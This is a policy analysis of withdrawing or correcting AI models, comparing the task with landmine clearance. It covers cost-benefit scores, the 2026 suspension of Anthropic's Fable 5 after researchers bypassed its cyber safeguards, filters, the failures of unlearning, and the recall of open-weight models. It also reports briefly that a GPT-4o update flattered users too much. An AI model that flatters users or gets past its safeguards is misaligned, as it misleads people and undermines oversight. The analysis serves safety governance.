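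On the most cautious assumptions in the 2023 version, Mozambique's output in 2017 was $275 million to $400 million higher than it would have been without clearance. The gain was $630 million to $900 million if the country also would not have improved its roads without clearance. Clearance cost a total of about $290 million to $320 million. Chiovelli and colleagues conclude that it was worth the cost only if the effects on market access are included. But they seem to compare one year's extra output with more than two decades of spending. If the gains recur every year, local benefits alone might eventually cover the cost.

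They also simulated a different order of work. In each period, deminers cleared the same number of localities as in reality, but they began with the routes between the main ports and the interior, followed by the highway linking the south to the rest of the country. By 2009, average market access would have been about 23 per cent higher than it was. Market access would have improved less in 282 localities that deminers had cleared by then but that the simulation left until later. Real planners could not have followed this order exactly, because their surveys had missed most of the hazards.

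Evidence from Colombia suggests that incomplete clearance may bring little benefit. *Landmines* (Prem, Purroy and Vargas, 2021) uses detailed records of demining between 2004 and 2019 to compare areas already cleared with areas still waiting. In a later version, Prem and colleagues report that humanitarian demining raised economic activity and school achievement, especially in places with better access to markets. Economic activity did not rise where soldiers had removed some of the mines during military operations, probably because a farmer can't safely use a field that may still contain a mine.

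Partial withdrawal of an AI capability is useful in some cases. If a bank disables a faulty lending model in half its branches, customers of those branches benefit immediately. But if someone needs only one copy of a model to misuse it, deleting half the copies may change nothing.

### The objection that this favours richer land

Cost-benefit calculations tend to direct clearance towards farmers who are already better off. In UNDP's figures for Laos, a flat hectare beside an all-weather road costs $3,500 to clear and is worth $4,349, a gain of $849. A flat but remote hectare costs $4,400 and is worth $3,000, a loss of $1,400. The remote field yields less because its farmer has poorer access to fertiliser, seed and buyers. The household that depends on that field may also be the one most at risk of hunger.

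UNDP responds by openly changing the calculation to reflect what the programme values. One way is to assign every field the average clearance cost of $4,000, much as a post office charges the same for a letter to a remote village as for one across town. This raises the yearly return on the remote field from 7.7 to 8.7 per cent and lowers the return on the roadside field from 14.9 to 13.1 per cent, so the roadside field still ranks first, but by a smaller margin.

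Another way is to give more weight to food for people who do not have enough. In UNDP's example, each ton of rice that such a household will eat counts as 1.25 tons. This lowers the yield needed to justify clearing a field from about 3 tons per hectare to 2.82 for a household of two and 2.40 for a household of seven, which will eat more of the crop itself. Managers can put these thresholds in a table for team leaders to use on site.

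This only partly answers the objection. A family of four whose remote field yields 2.5 tons per hectare still doesn't qualify, and economics can't establish that the right weight is 1.25 rather than 2. But donors and villagers can see the weight and argue about it, which is much harder when a manager informally favours one village.

UNDP also suggests giving a community a budget to spend on clearance, a water supply, road repairs or other improvements. Almost any village will accept free clearance, so acceptance is weak evidence of how much mines matter there compared with other problems. Spending a limited budget on clearance is much stronger evidence.

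### A priority score for AI

The same reasoning gives a rough score for ranking AI withdrawals:

priority = (harm per month × months the hazard would last × share of copies reachable) ÷ cost

The number of months is how long the harm would continue if nobody acted. The cost is the full cost of withdrawal, including replacement. If harm and cost are both in dollars, the score is the dollars of harm prevented per dollar spent. A score below 1 corresponds to a field below the cut-off.

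The table ranks three invented cases.

| Case | Harm per month | Months | Share reachable | Harm prevented | Cost | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hosted model | $4m | 6 | 1.0 | $24m | $8m | 3 |
| Open weights | $10m | 6 | 0.1 | $6m | $2m | 3 |
| Embedded component | $1m | 36 | 0.7 | $25.2m | $5m | 5 |

The embedded component comes first although it does the least harm per month, because it would otherwise stay in use for three years. Discounting at 12 per cent a year would reduce its score to about 4.3, which is still the highest. The open weights do the most harm, but the developer can reach only a tenth of the copies. Even a successful withdrawal would leave $54 million of harm, so the developer should also look for ways to protect the likely victims.

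The hosted model and the open weights have the same score, but a limited budget can make one a better choice than the other. With $8 million, the developer could withdraw the hosted model and prevent $24 million of harm, or it could spend $7 million dealing with the embedded component and the open weights and prevent $31.2 million.

If the developer can afford all three but has to do them one at a time, the best order is different. The score helps to decide which jobs to pay for, but the cost of delay is a better guide to which to start first. A month's delay costs $4 million for the hosted model, $1 million for the reachable open weights and $0.7 million for the embedded component. If the jobs each take about the same time, the hosted model should go first and the embedded component last.

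The share of copies that can be reached is probably the easiest figure to misuse. The formula treats every copy as equally harmful, but people who delete a model on request are likely to be the least dangerous users. If the reachable tenth of the open-weight copies caused only a hundredth of the harm, the score would fall from 3 to 0.3 and the withdrawal would no longer be worthwhile. The developer needs to estimate the share of *harm* that the reachable copies cause, and should use the share of copies only if it has no better estimate.

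Estimates in dollars can also repeat the bias towards richer land. A fault that loses an investment bank $1 million would rank above one that wrongly stops benefit payments worth $200,000 to poor families, although the families may suffer far more. A developer can weight some harms more heavily, as UNDP did with rice, as long as it publishes the weights and applies them to every case.

Few developers could estimate harm per month very precisely. The designers of early surveys of mined communities had a similar problem, and they chose a simple score based on the type of contamination, the resources it blocked and the number of recent victims. UNDP warns that collecting more detailed figures at that stage, such as the size of each mined area, would have made the data less reliable. A developer could likewise begin by rating each harm as low, medium or high, and estimate dollar amounts only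 where they might change the order of withdrawal.

### When an equal model is freely available

Withdrawing a model prevents less harm if its users can easily get another that is just as capable. If a fraudster can download an equally good model the same afternoon, the withdrawal delays the fraud by a few hours. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the risk that releasing a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Withdrawing the model removes only this added risk.

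Suppose all the harm from the hosted model in the invented example comes from deliberate misuse. Each month of harm prevented adds 0.5 to the model's score. If an equally capable open-weight model appears after three months, the score falls from 3 to 1.5. If it appears after one month, the score is 0.5, and the losses from withdrawal exceed the harm it prevents.

The lag between closed and open models therefore limits how long such a withdrawal remains useful. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest closed ones. Withdrawing a newly released leading model could prevent months of misuse, while withdrawing one that is well over a year old would probably achieve much less. This is only a rough guide, because the lag in a particular skill, such as finding security flaws, may differ from the lag in overall ability. A developer should first test the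 best open-weight models on the capability it wants to withdraw.

Marginal risk matters less when the harm comes from a malfunction. If a hospital's triage software wrongly sends patients home, the danger to them is the same whether or not a similar model is available for download. Removing the component prevents the harm as long as its replacement works better. In the invented example, the embedded component would keep its score of 5 if its harm came from such faults.

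Reasoning about marginal risk can also mislead developers when each considers only its own model. Imagine that two companies host equally capable models, and criminals could use either one to cause the same $24 million of harm over six months. Withdrawing either model costs $8 million. If only one company withdraws its model, the criminals switch to the other and cause the same harm. If both companies act, they spend $16 million and prevent $24 million of harm, a score of 1.5. Similarly, clearing only one of two minefields on a road leaves the road closed. Acting together works only while nobody has released an equally capable model with open weights.

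## Switching off or correcting a model that its developer hosts

A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours. Most of the cost comes afterwards, from what customers lose while the model is unavailable and from the work of making it acceptable again. The clearest example is from June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models three days after their release.

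### Four ways to respond

| Response | What the developer needs beforehand | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | Control over every server, including partners' | Harmless uses stop along with harmful ones |
| Reversion to an earlier version | An earlier version that is safer and still ready to run | Customers lose the improvements |
| Restricted access | A reliable way to tell users or tasks apart | The developer excludes some people wrongly |
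| Correction | A fix that works, and a test to show it | The hazard continues until the fix is ready |

A developer can use several methods in turn to correct a model it hosts, as OpenAI did with the faulty GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday it saw that the model was flattering users too much, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

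Nobody lost access to ChatGPT, and few customers could have come to rely on the new version so quickly. OpenAI had more trouble noticing the fault than reversing it. The company later said that some expert testers had felt before release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it went ahead because its standard tests and trials with users looked good.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

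Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both are built on the same model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability.

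After the government learned of Amazon's report, Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12. As Anthropic describes it in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The law firm Spencer Fane writes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

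Formally, this was a restriction, since Americans could keep using the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, quickly enforcing a distinction by nationality would be nearly impossible for software with so many users. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

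In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The export lawyer Loveless gives the case for acting so fast in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials believed a bypass could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and assess the technical merits later. An official said the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

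Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to such bypasses, so the same standard would halt nearly every new release across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit the flaw.

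This argument from marginal risk is a strong reply to Amazon's report, although Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. It answers Lutnick's letter less well, because a foreign intelligence service might want the model for abilities that Amazon never tested. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, some people blamed the order on Anthropic sharing a powerful version with a South Korean telecom company, and others blamed Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. Outsiders therefore cannot be sure which hazard the government wanted to remove, which makes it hard to judge whether the shutdown worked.

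Access came back in stages. On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned to Anthropic's own platforms the next day and to the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft soon afterwards.

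### What the suspension cost

Most of the costs of withdrawal were close to zero because Anthropic had no copies to search for and could reach its customers with a single announcement.

Restoring the models took more work than switching them off. Anthropic spent over two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new filter. It also promised the government early access to future models, staff to work alongside official testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Anthropic has not published the cost of these commitments and might have made some of them anyway, but together they probably cost far more than the shutdown.

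Customers had to replace Fable. Many could move to Opus 4.8, which was less capable but cost $25 per million output tokens (fragments of words) instead of Fable's $50, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). Anthropic therefore lost income even from customers who switched to Opus. The research firm Forrester thought direct losses were limited because businesses had had only about 72 hours to build Fable into their systems. Withdrawing a model after a year of use would probably disrupt businesses much more.

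The closest thing to a measured loss comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many companies' models. The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) tracked each company's share of the text that users sent to models there.

| Company | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 23–29 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.3% |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 10.6% |
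| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |

Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points from its peak, and the post concludes that Z.ai took most of this, which seems too strong. MiniMax lost 4.3 points over the same fortnight without any government order against it. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model at a tenth of Fable's price, on June 16, and it would have attracted users even without the suspension. The starting week matters too. Anthropic's traffic fell from 5.95 trillion tokens in the week of Fable's release to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June, but it had been only about 4.6 trillion the week before the release. OpenRouter's figures also leave out people who use Anthropic's own apps or buy from it directly. Anthropic may well have lost customers because of the suspension, but these figures can't show how many.

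Investors had reason to worry about another suspension. During the June suspension, FutureSearch kept its central forecast of Anthropic's yearly revenue in May 2027 at $93 billion, but lowered the bottom of its range for the company's stock-market value from $750 billion to $627 billion. It reversed most of that cut after the government lifted the controls. Anthropic went public in November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected. Its prospectus warned that similar actions could recur and do "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), but the warning didn't include an estimate of what the June suspension had cost.

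Some of the damage to trust outlasted the shutdown. On July 12 the developer Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI was winning users simply because people were unsure whether they would keep access to Fable. By then the uncertainty was about Anthropic's own limits on subscribers' use, so the government caused only part of it. The order may also have affected other American companies. An industry source told Axios that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American models if Washington seemed able to switch them off (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

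### Notice, migration and records

Anthropic could not warn its customers. A developer that chooses its own date has to weigh the time customers need against the harm that continues until then. If the hazard is deliberate misuse, notice also lets misusers plan around the deadline. A short restriction on the dangerous function, followed by a longer notice period for everything else, would often be a reasonable compromise.

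Customers may not know everywhere they use the model. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to check internal tools, sales platforms and automated agents as well as direct logins. A program may call the model under another name, or switch to the newest model automatically. An outside supplier may keep sending requests to a suspended model until the customer stops it. Each system that depends on the model then needs a substitute, and the firm warned that company policies, promises to clients or industry rules might require a review before the switch. A developer can shorten this work by sending each customer a list of the accounts and programs that recently called the model.

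Customers and developers should both keep records before they change anything. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to record when access ended and which model they used instead. Developers also need the conversations that revealed the fault, the exact version of the model, and its filter settings, or they may be unable to reproduce the problem and test a fix. Anthropic had already required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable so that it could study bypasses, and it acknowledged that this had a real downside with customers. Thirty days would have been too short if the dispute had lasted until the autumn, so in a longer suspension a developer should set aside the relevant records before they expire.

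The developer must eventually restore or retire the model, and the choice is easier if it has said in advance what would justify restoration. The June order came with no published test that Anthropic could pass. Anthropic has since proposed scoring bypasses on four criteria: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find. By Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability. The proposal would be more useful with agreed scores for suspending and restoring a model.

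### Retiring a model that people are attached to

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, some users lost a model they regarded as a friend, a loss that a business's records would not show. OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. In January 2026 OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would remove the model again, and it did so on February 13. OpenAI said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but ChatGPT's audience was so large that this could have been hundreds of thousands of people.

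A better model can replace the old one for someone who needs working code, but not necessarily for someone who misses the old one's personality. This loss is hard to count because the attachment may be part of the hazard. Users who depend on a model's approval may be the most upset by its removal and also the most exposed to faults like those of the April update. This is a reason to give them notice and perhaps support, rather than keep the model indefinitely. It is also a reason not to judge the loss from a retirement by the percentage of users affected.

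### Filters, retraining and unlearning

Correcting a model may avoid these losses. The quickest correction is usually a filter, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's new filter for Fable blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. When it blocks a request, it tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The 99 per cent figure covers one known technique, so we can't infer from it how well the filter would stop a new one.

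Filters also block harmless requests. Anthropic sets its filters to catch some requests that are probably innocent, so that someone who gets slightly past the boundary still can't reach anything dangerous. The new filter interrupted routine coding and debugging more often than the old one. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that users also complained about blocked answers to basic biology questions.

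When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a model receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that catches 99 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest will stop 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99 per cent of the requests it blocks will be harmless.

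The developer can instead change the model itself. The most thorough way is to remove the dangerous material from the training data and train again from the start. Casper and colleagues describe a filtering method that needed less than 1 per cent of the computing power of the training that followed, though it also removed many harmless documents. Repeating the training is the expensive part, and a filtering mistake may not show until the training ends. Casper and colleagues also leave open whether filtering can separate skills as closely linked as attacking and defending computer systems, which was the difficulty with Fable.

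Machine unlearning tries to avoid a full retraining by training an existing model to lose specific knowledge. In a simple version, the developer collects text the model should forget and text it should still handle well, then adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

error on text to keep − λ × error on text to forget

Here error measures how badly the model predicts the text, and λ sets how strongly the developer pushes for forgetting. The model keeps the knowledge if λ is too small and gets worse at everything else if λ is too large. Even when λ seems right, the model may have learned only to stop giving the answers while the knowledge remains in its weights.

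Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights. They applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them, and then asked it about the others, which nobody could work out from the retrained ones. The model recovered 88 per cent of the accuracy it had before unlearning. The retraining had not supplied those answers, so the model must still have held them.

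Knowledge can return even when nobody is trying to recover it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) took models that had undergone unlearning and stored their weights less precisely, a common way of making a model cheaper to run. Before compression, the models retained an average of 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose; at 4 bits per weight, they retained 83 per cent. The rounding probably erased the small changes that unlearning had made to the weights.

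These results matter less for a hosted model, because customers cannot normally alter or compress its weights. If customers can only send prompts, unlearning may be a useful barrier alongside a filter. But some developers let customers train their own versions of a hosted model, and many developers compress models to save money, so they should repeat their tests each time a model is trained further or compressed. Unlearning gives much less protection if the weights leak.

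### Who can order a withdrawal

The June directive was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department require an export licence immediately. According to Lawfare, the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The letter barred Anthropic from serving foreigners without a licence, and other users lost access too because it was difficult in practice to separate the two groups.

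It is unclear how far this power extends. One question, raised in an essay from Harvard Law Review, is whether a company exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply. If it does not, the department might be able to stop a developer from sending weights overseas but not from letting people abroad use the model. In a June 18 letter, members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process for controlling emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

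R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the directive amounted to compulsory approval of new models, which the president's executive order had explicitly ruled out earlier that month. Loveless's defence, that officials must sometimes act before the facts are settled, is reasonable for a pause of a few days but weakens as officials have more time to examine the evidence. Mine surveyors need credible information before they list land as suspect. Emergency orders could have a similar safeguard, expiring unless officials produce their evidence by a fixed date.

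The European Commission has a slower procedure. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it may ask a provider to comply with its obligations, to reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make any commitments the provider offers binding. Although the Act calls these measures requests, a provider that refuses one can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

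The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further and ordered companies to destroy models. Everalbum's photo-storage app had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition without proper consent. In 2021 the FTC required the company to delete the models and algorithms as well as the pictures it had wrongly kept. In 2022 it imposed similar terms on WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, whose Kurbo app had collected children's data without their parents' permission. Both companies settled, so no court ruled in either case on how far the FTC's power reaches.

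These orders covered any model developed "in whole or in part" with the data, so unlearning the data would not have been enough. That was manageable for a photo app, but a similar order covering a leading general-purpose model could force its developer to repeat the whole training run, even if the unlawful data were a tiny part of the total. The developer would also have to agree with the regulator on which records to destroy and which to keep as evidence.

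## Recalling model weights that the public has downloaded

A developer can take down its own download page for a model in minutes. Removing the remaining copies depends on the sites that host them, the companies that use the model, and individuals whose names the developer may not know. Developers and hosting sites have attempted several withdrawals since 2023. There is no sign that any of them removed every copy, but at least one seems to have made the models much harder to find.

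### What a developer can still do

| Step | Main cost | Copies it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Delist the files | Almost nothing for the developer, but software that fetches the files automatically stops working | Every copy that someone has already downloaded |
| Ask hosting sites to remove copies and derivatives | Staff or lawyers' time to find the pages and write to the hosts | Private disks, file-sharing networks and hosts that refuse |
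| Revoke the licence | Legal advice and perhaps a lawsuit | Anonymous holders and anyone willing to ignore the licence |
| Publish a safer version | Retraining and testing | Old copies whose holders do not update, and derivatives of them |
| Warn known users | Contact records and support staff | People who got the model from somebody else |

Asking a host to remove copies can cost very little per copy when the copies are stored together. In Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), a contractor complained to the code-sharing site GitHub about one repository connected with Meta's LLaMA model, and said that most of its forks, the copies other users had made of it, infringed Meta's rights in the same way. GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories. Even if the notice had cost $1,000 to prepare, the cost per repository would have been about $2.50.

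The host still has to agree to remove a model, and its decisions may not be consistent. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), Hugging Face staff took down a model that imitated China's president, Xi Jinping, singing, citing a clause in the licence of another project that the model relied on. But 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the site still hosted similar models of President Biden.

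The Xi case shows that licence terms can lead to a removal without a court if a host chooses to act on them. Enforcing the terms in court would be much harder. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights, and that a developer may be unable to sue someone who received the model from another user. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) reported no known attempt by a developer to enforce responsible-use terms in court as of December 2024, even where misuse was clear.

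Some licences also rule out revocation. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under the Apache 2.0 licence, which describes its copyright grant as irrevocable. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) explains that a developer might regret such terms because it is virtually impossible to know in advance every use one will want to forbid. Where a licence does allow revocation, companies with lawyers and reputations to protect are the most likely to comply, while a fraudster using a downloaded copy has little reason to do so.

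Publishing a safer version takes the same retraining and testing as correcting a hosted model, but it helps only those who choose to install it, as Tse and colleagues point out. Derivative models keep the old flaw until their makers rebuild them from the new version.

Warnings have a similar limit. Meta had a list of the researchers it had approved to use LLaMA and could have written to each of them, but the list would not have included the people who downloaded the leaked copy.

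### LLaMA, WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5

Meta offered the first LLaMA only to approved researchers on February 24, 2023, but about a week later someone posted a link to the whole model on the forum 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The link used BitTorrent, which lets people who download a file pass pieces of it to one another, so there was no central server to shut down. Users also put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face.

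Meta's notice to GitHub is dated March 20, more than two weeks after the leak. The notice could get pages removed from GitHub, but it could not remove the various torrents that CyberScoop reported. Someone had asked Meta to add a torrent link to its own GitHub page. In June, two US senators complained to Mark Zuckerberg that the model was available to anyone in the world without oversight (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). Nobody seems to have published how many copies survive, or how many people used them before and after the takedowns.

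Microsoft acted much faster with WizardLM-2 in April 2024, deleting the model within hours because its researchers had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the files and put them back on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI, a company that ran models for customers, had also put WizardLM-2 online. Its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, written after Microsoft's withdrawal, still invited readers to try the model.

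Microsoft made WizardLM-2 by further training Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model from the company Mistral, so even a complete recall would have removed only what Microsoft had added. It is also unclear how much harm a recall would have prevented, since Microsoft withdrew the model because of a missing test, not because it had found a particular danger.

The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been public for almost two years when the company Runway removed it from its original Hugging Face page in 2024. By then, people had built many other models on it. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight model-sharing sites for image models whose makers openly advertised them for uses that the sites prohibit or restrict. As of May 2026, they found 4,812 that named a Stable Diffusion 1.x or 2.x model as their base. The count shows that removing a base model's page leaves its derivatives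 in circulation. It doesn't measure the effect of the delisting, because it covers several versions and includes models that people made before Runway acted.

### The Civitai purge

The largest documented removal took place on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned models designed to reproduce real people's likenesses. Many people had used these models to make nonconsensual pornography of women. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

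Users had already begun saving the models when Civitai first hinted at new rules, and when it announced them, it gave uploaders a short period before the deletions. Hundreds of people joined a Discord channel to organise the work, and some shared software that moved models to Hugging Face in batches. Within about two months, more than 5,000 of the deleted models were back online there, under bland names such as "Test model". A separate website listed which page held which model.

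Two months after the purge, 45,000 of the 50,000 models that Civitai removed had not returned to the largest alternative host. Some of them were probably on other sites or private disks, and the volunteers may have saved the most popular models first. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) is right that Civitai's rule could not eliminate copies that people had already downloaded. But the paper and several news reports go too far when they treat the reappearance of the other 5,000 as proof that models outlive a ban.

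A comparison of two surveys also suggests that the visible supply fell. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, 2025), published in the month of the ban, found almost 35,000 deepfake models, mainly on Civitai. A year later, Wang and colleagues found only 935 models on eight sites that openly offered the likenesses of real people. The two studies used different search methods, so the true fall could be much smaller. Wang and colleagues searched by keyword, which would miss a deepfake model called "Test model", although someone casually browsing for deepfake models would miss it too.

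The ban did little to stop people from making other kinds of harmful models. Civitai had tightened its general content rules on April 23. Wang and colleagues counted 451 new harmful models on the site that month and 446 in May. The day after the April change, a large batch of Civitai's harmful models appeared on an archive site with no published content policy.

Hugging Face could have removed many of the re-uploaded models under its own rules, which forbid sexual content made without explicit consent. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found archived models with explicit filenames that broke this rule. Some violating models stayed up even after the site removed others, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025). The law gave the site little extra reason to act, because when Transformer investigated, the United States and the United Kingdom had banned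 sharing the images but had not explicitly banned distributing the tools. An EU ban on AI systems designed to make such images was due to take effect on December 2, 2026, according to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), so it is too early to know whether it will change hosts' behaviour.

### Counting downloads and derivatives

Even a small derivative model can spread widely before anyone removes it. People had downloaded the 35,000 deepfake models in Hawkins's study almost 15 million times, or about 430 times per model on average. The models in Wang and colleagues' study averaged 8,801 downloads, but one had more than 19 million, so the average is a poor estimate for a typical model.

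Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) provide the most complete map of which models derive from which in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*. In October 2025 they collected records of 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face and identified 1,033,781 links between a model and one derived from it. They picked out 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses and found 133,812 descendants within ten steps, roughly 70 per original.

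The restrictions soon disappeared from view. On the curve that Xu and colleagues fitted to their data, the share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps:

share still showing the restriction = 0.5^(steps ÷ 1.31)

This gives about 59 per cent after one step, 35 per cent after two and 20 per cent after three. By the seventh step, only 9 per cent of models had enough public evidence for an outsider to judge which restrictions applied. A recall notice that relied on each developer to pass it on would probably also reach a smaller share of developers at each step.

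Python packages kept their licence terms for longer, although the curve fitted that data poorly. These packages list the other packages they need in a machine-readable form, while people who adapt a model often don't say where it came from. Xu and colleagues simulated two possible rules for Hugging Face. Letting models inherit missing licence information from their parents helped only with near-complete enforcement, because some lines of descent had no stated licence to inherit. Requiring every uploader to make a declaration helped even with moderate enforcement.

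Studies of what survives on archive sites need careful reading because a single site can skew the results. Wang and colleagues report that 41 per cent of the harmful models they found were copies mirrored from another site. But 85 per cent of those copies were on one archive that lists only mirrored models. On the other seven sites, mirrored copies made up only about 9 per cent of the harmful models.

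*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studies a 4chan board where people exchange sexual deepfakes. Nearly all the models for making sexual content that users shared there came through a single archive, and 63 per cent of those on the archive had at some point disappeared from the site where they were first posted. The study included only links that still worked, which excluded any model that had vanished completely, so it cannot show what share of deleted models survive.

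### Tracing where a model came from

A developer has to recognise a copy before asking for its removal. Exact copies are easy to identify by their hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents, because identical files always produce the same hash. The researchers Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic had recorded the hashes of the models Civitai deleted, which helped 404 Media find the re-uploaded versions despite their new names. A host could check every upload against such a list for very little money.

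A hash no longer identifies a model once someone alters it, because changing a single number in the weights produces a different hash. Casper and colleagues describe methods that can sometimes recognise an altered version.

One way to trace a model's provenance is a watermark, a signal that the developer plants in the model before release. It may be a faint pattern in the weights or an unusual response to a secret prompt. The second kind can work even when a company runs the model on its own servers and doesn't let anyone inspect the weights. But common changes such as further training, merging and compression can make watermarks undetectable, and the developer must have added one. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025 and found no mention of any method of tracing provenance.

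Heritage inference, which tests whether one model descends from another, needs no preparation. Further training usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so the original and the modified model remain far more alike than two models that different teams trained from scratch. A statistical test can estimate whether the similarity could be a coincidence. Comparing two models takes little computation, but tracing the ancestry of everything on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Recalling one model takes fewer, because the developer only has to compare it with others of the same design.

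These tests work best when a model is derived from a single earlier model. They are less reliable for merged models, which combine the weights of several models, and for distilled models, which are trained to imitate another model's answers. A distilled model may have learned the hazardous behaviour without sharing any of the original's weights. People can also deliberately alter a model to hide its origin.

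If a developer tested all 2.1 million repositories and the test flagged one in a thousand unrelated models, the developer could falsely accuse about 2,100 people. A person should therefore check each match before the developer sends a notice. None of these methods can find a copy on a private disk.

### When removal can outpace copying

Suppose hosts remove a fraction r of a model's public copies each month, and users then multiply the remaining copies by g. The number left is:

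copies next month = copies now × (1 − r) × g

The number of public copies falls only if (1 − r) × g is below 1. The table starts with 1,000 copies and assumes that hosts remove 90 per cent of them.

| Monthly multiplication (g) | Copies after one month if r is 0.9 | Removal rate needed to hold the stock level |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100 | 0% |
| 2 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 500 | 80% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 90% |
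| 20 | 2,000 | 95% |

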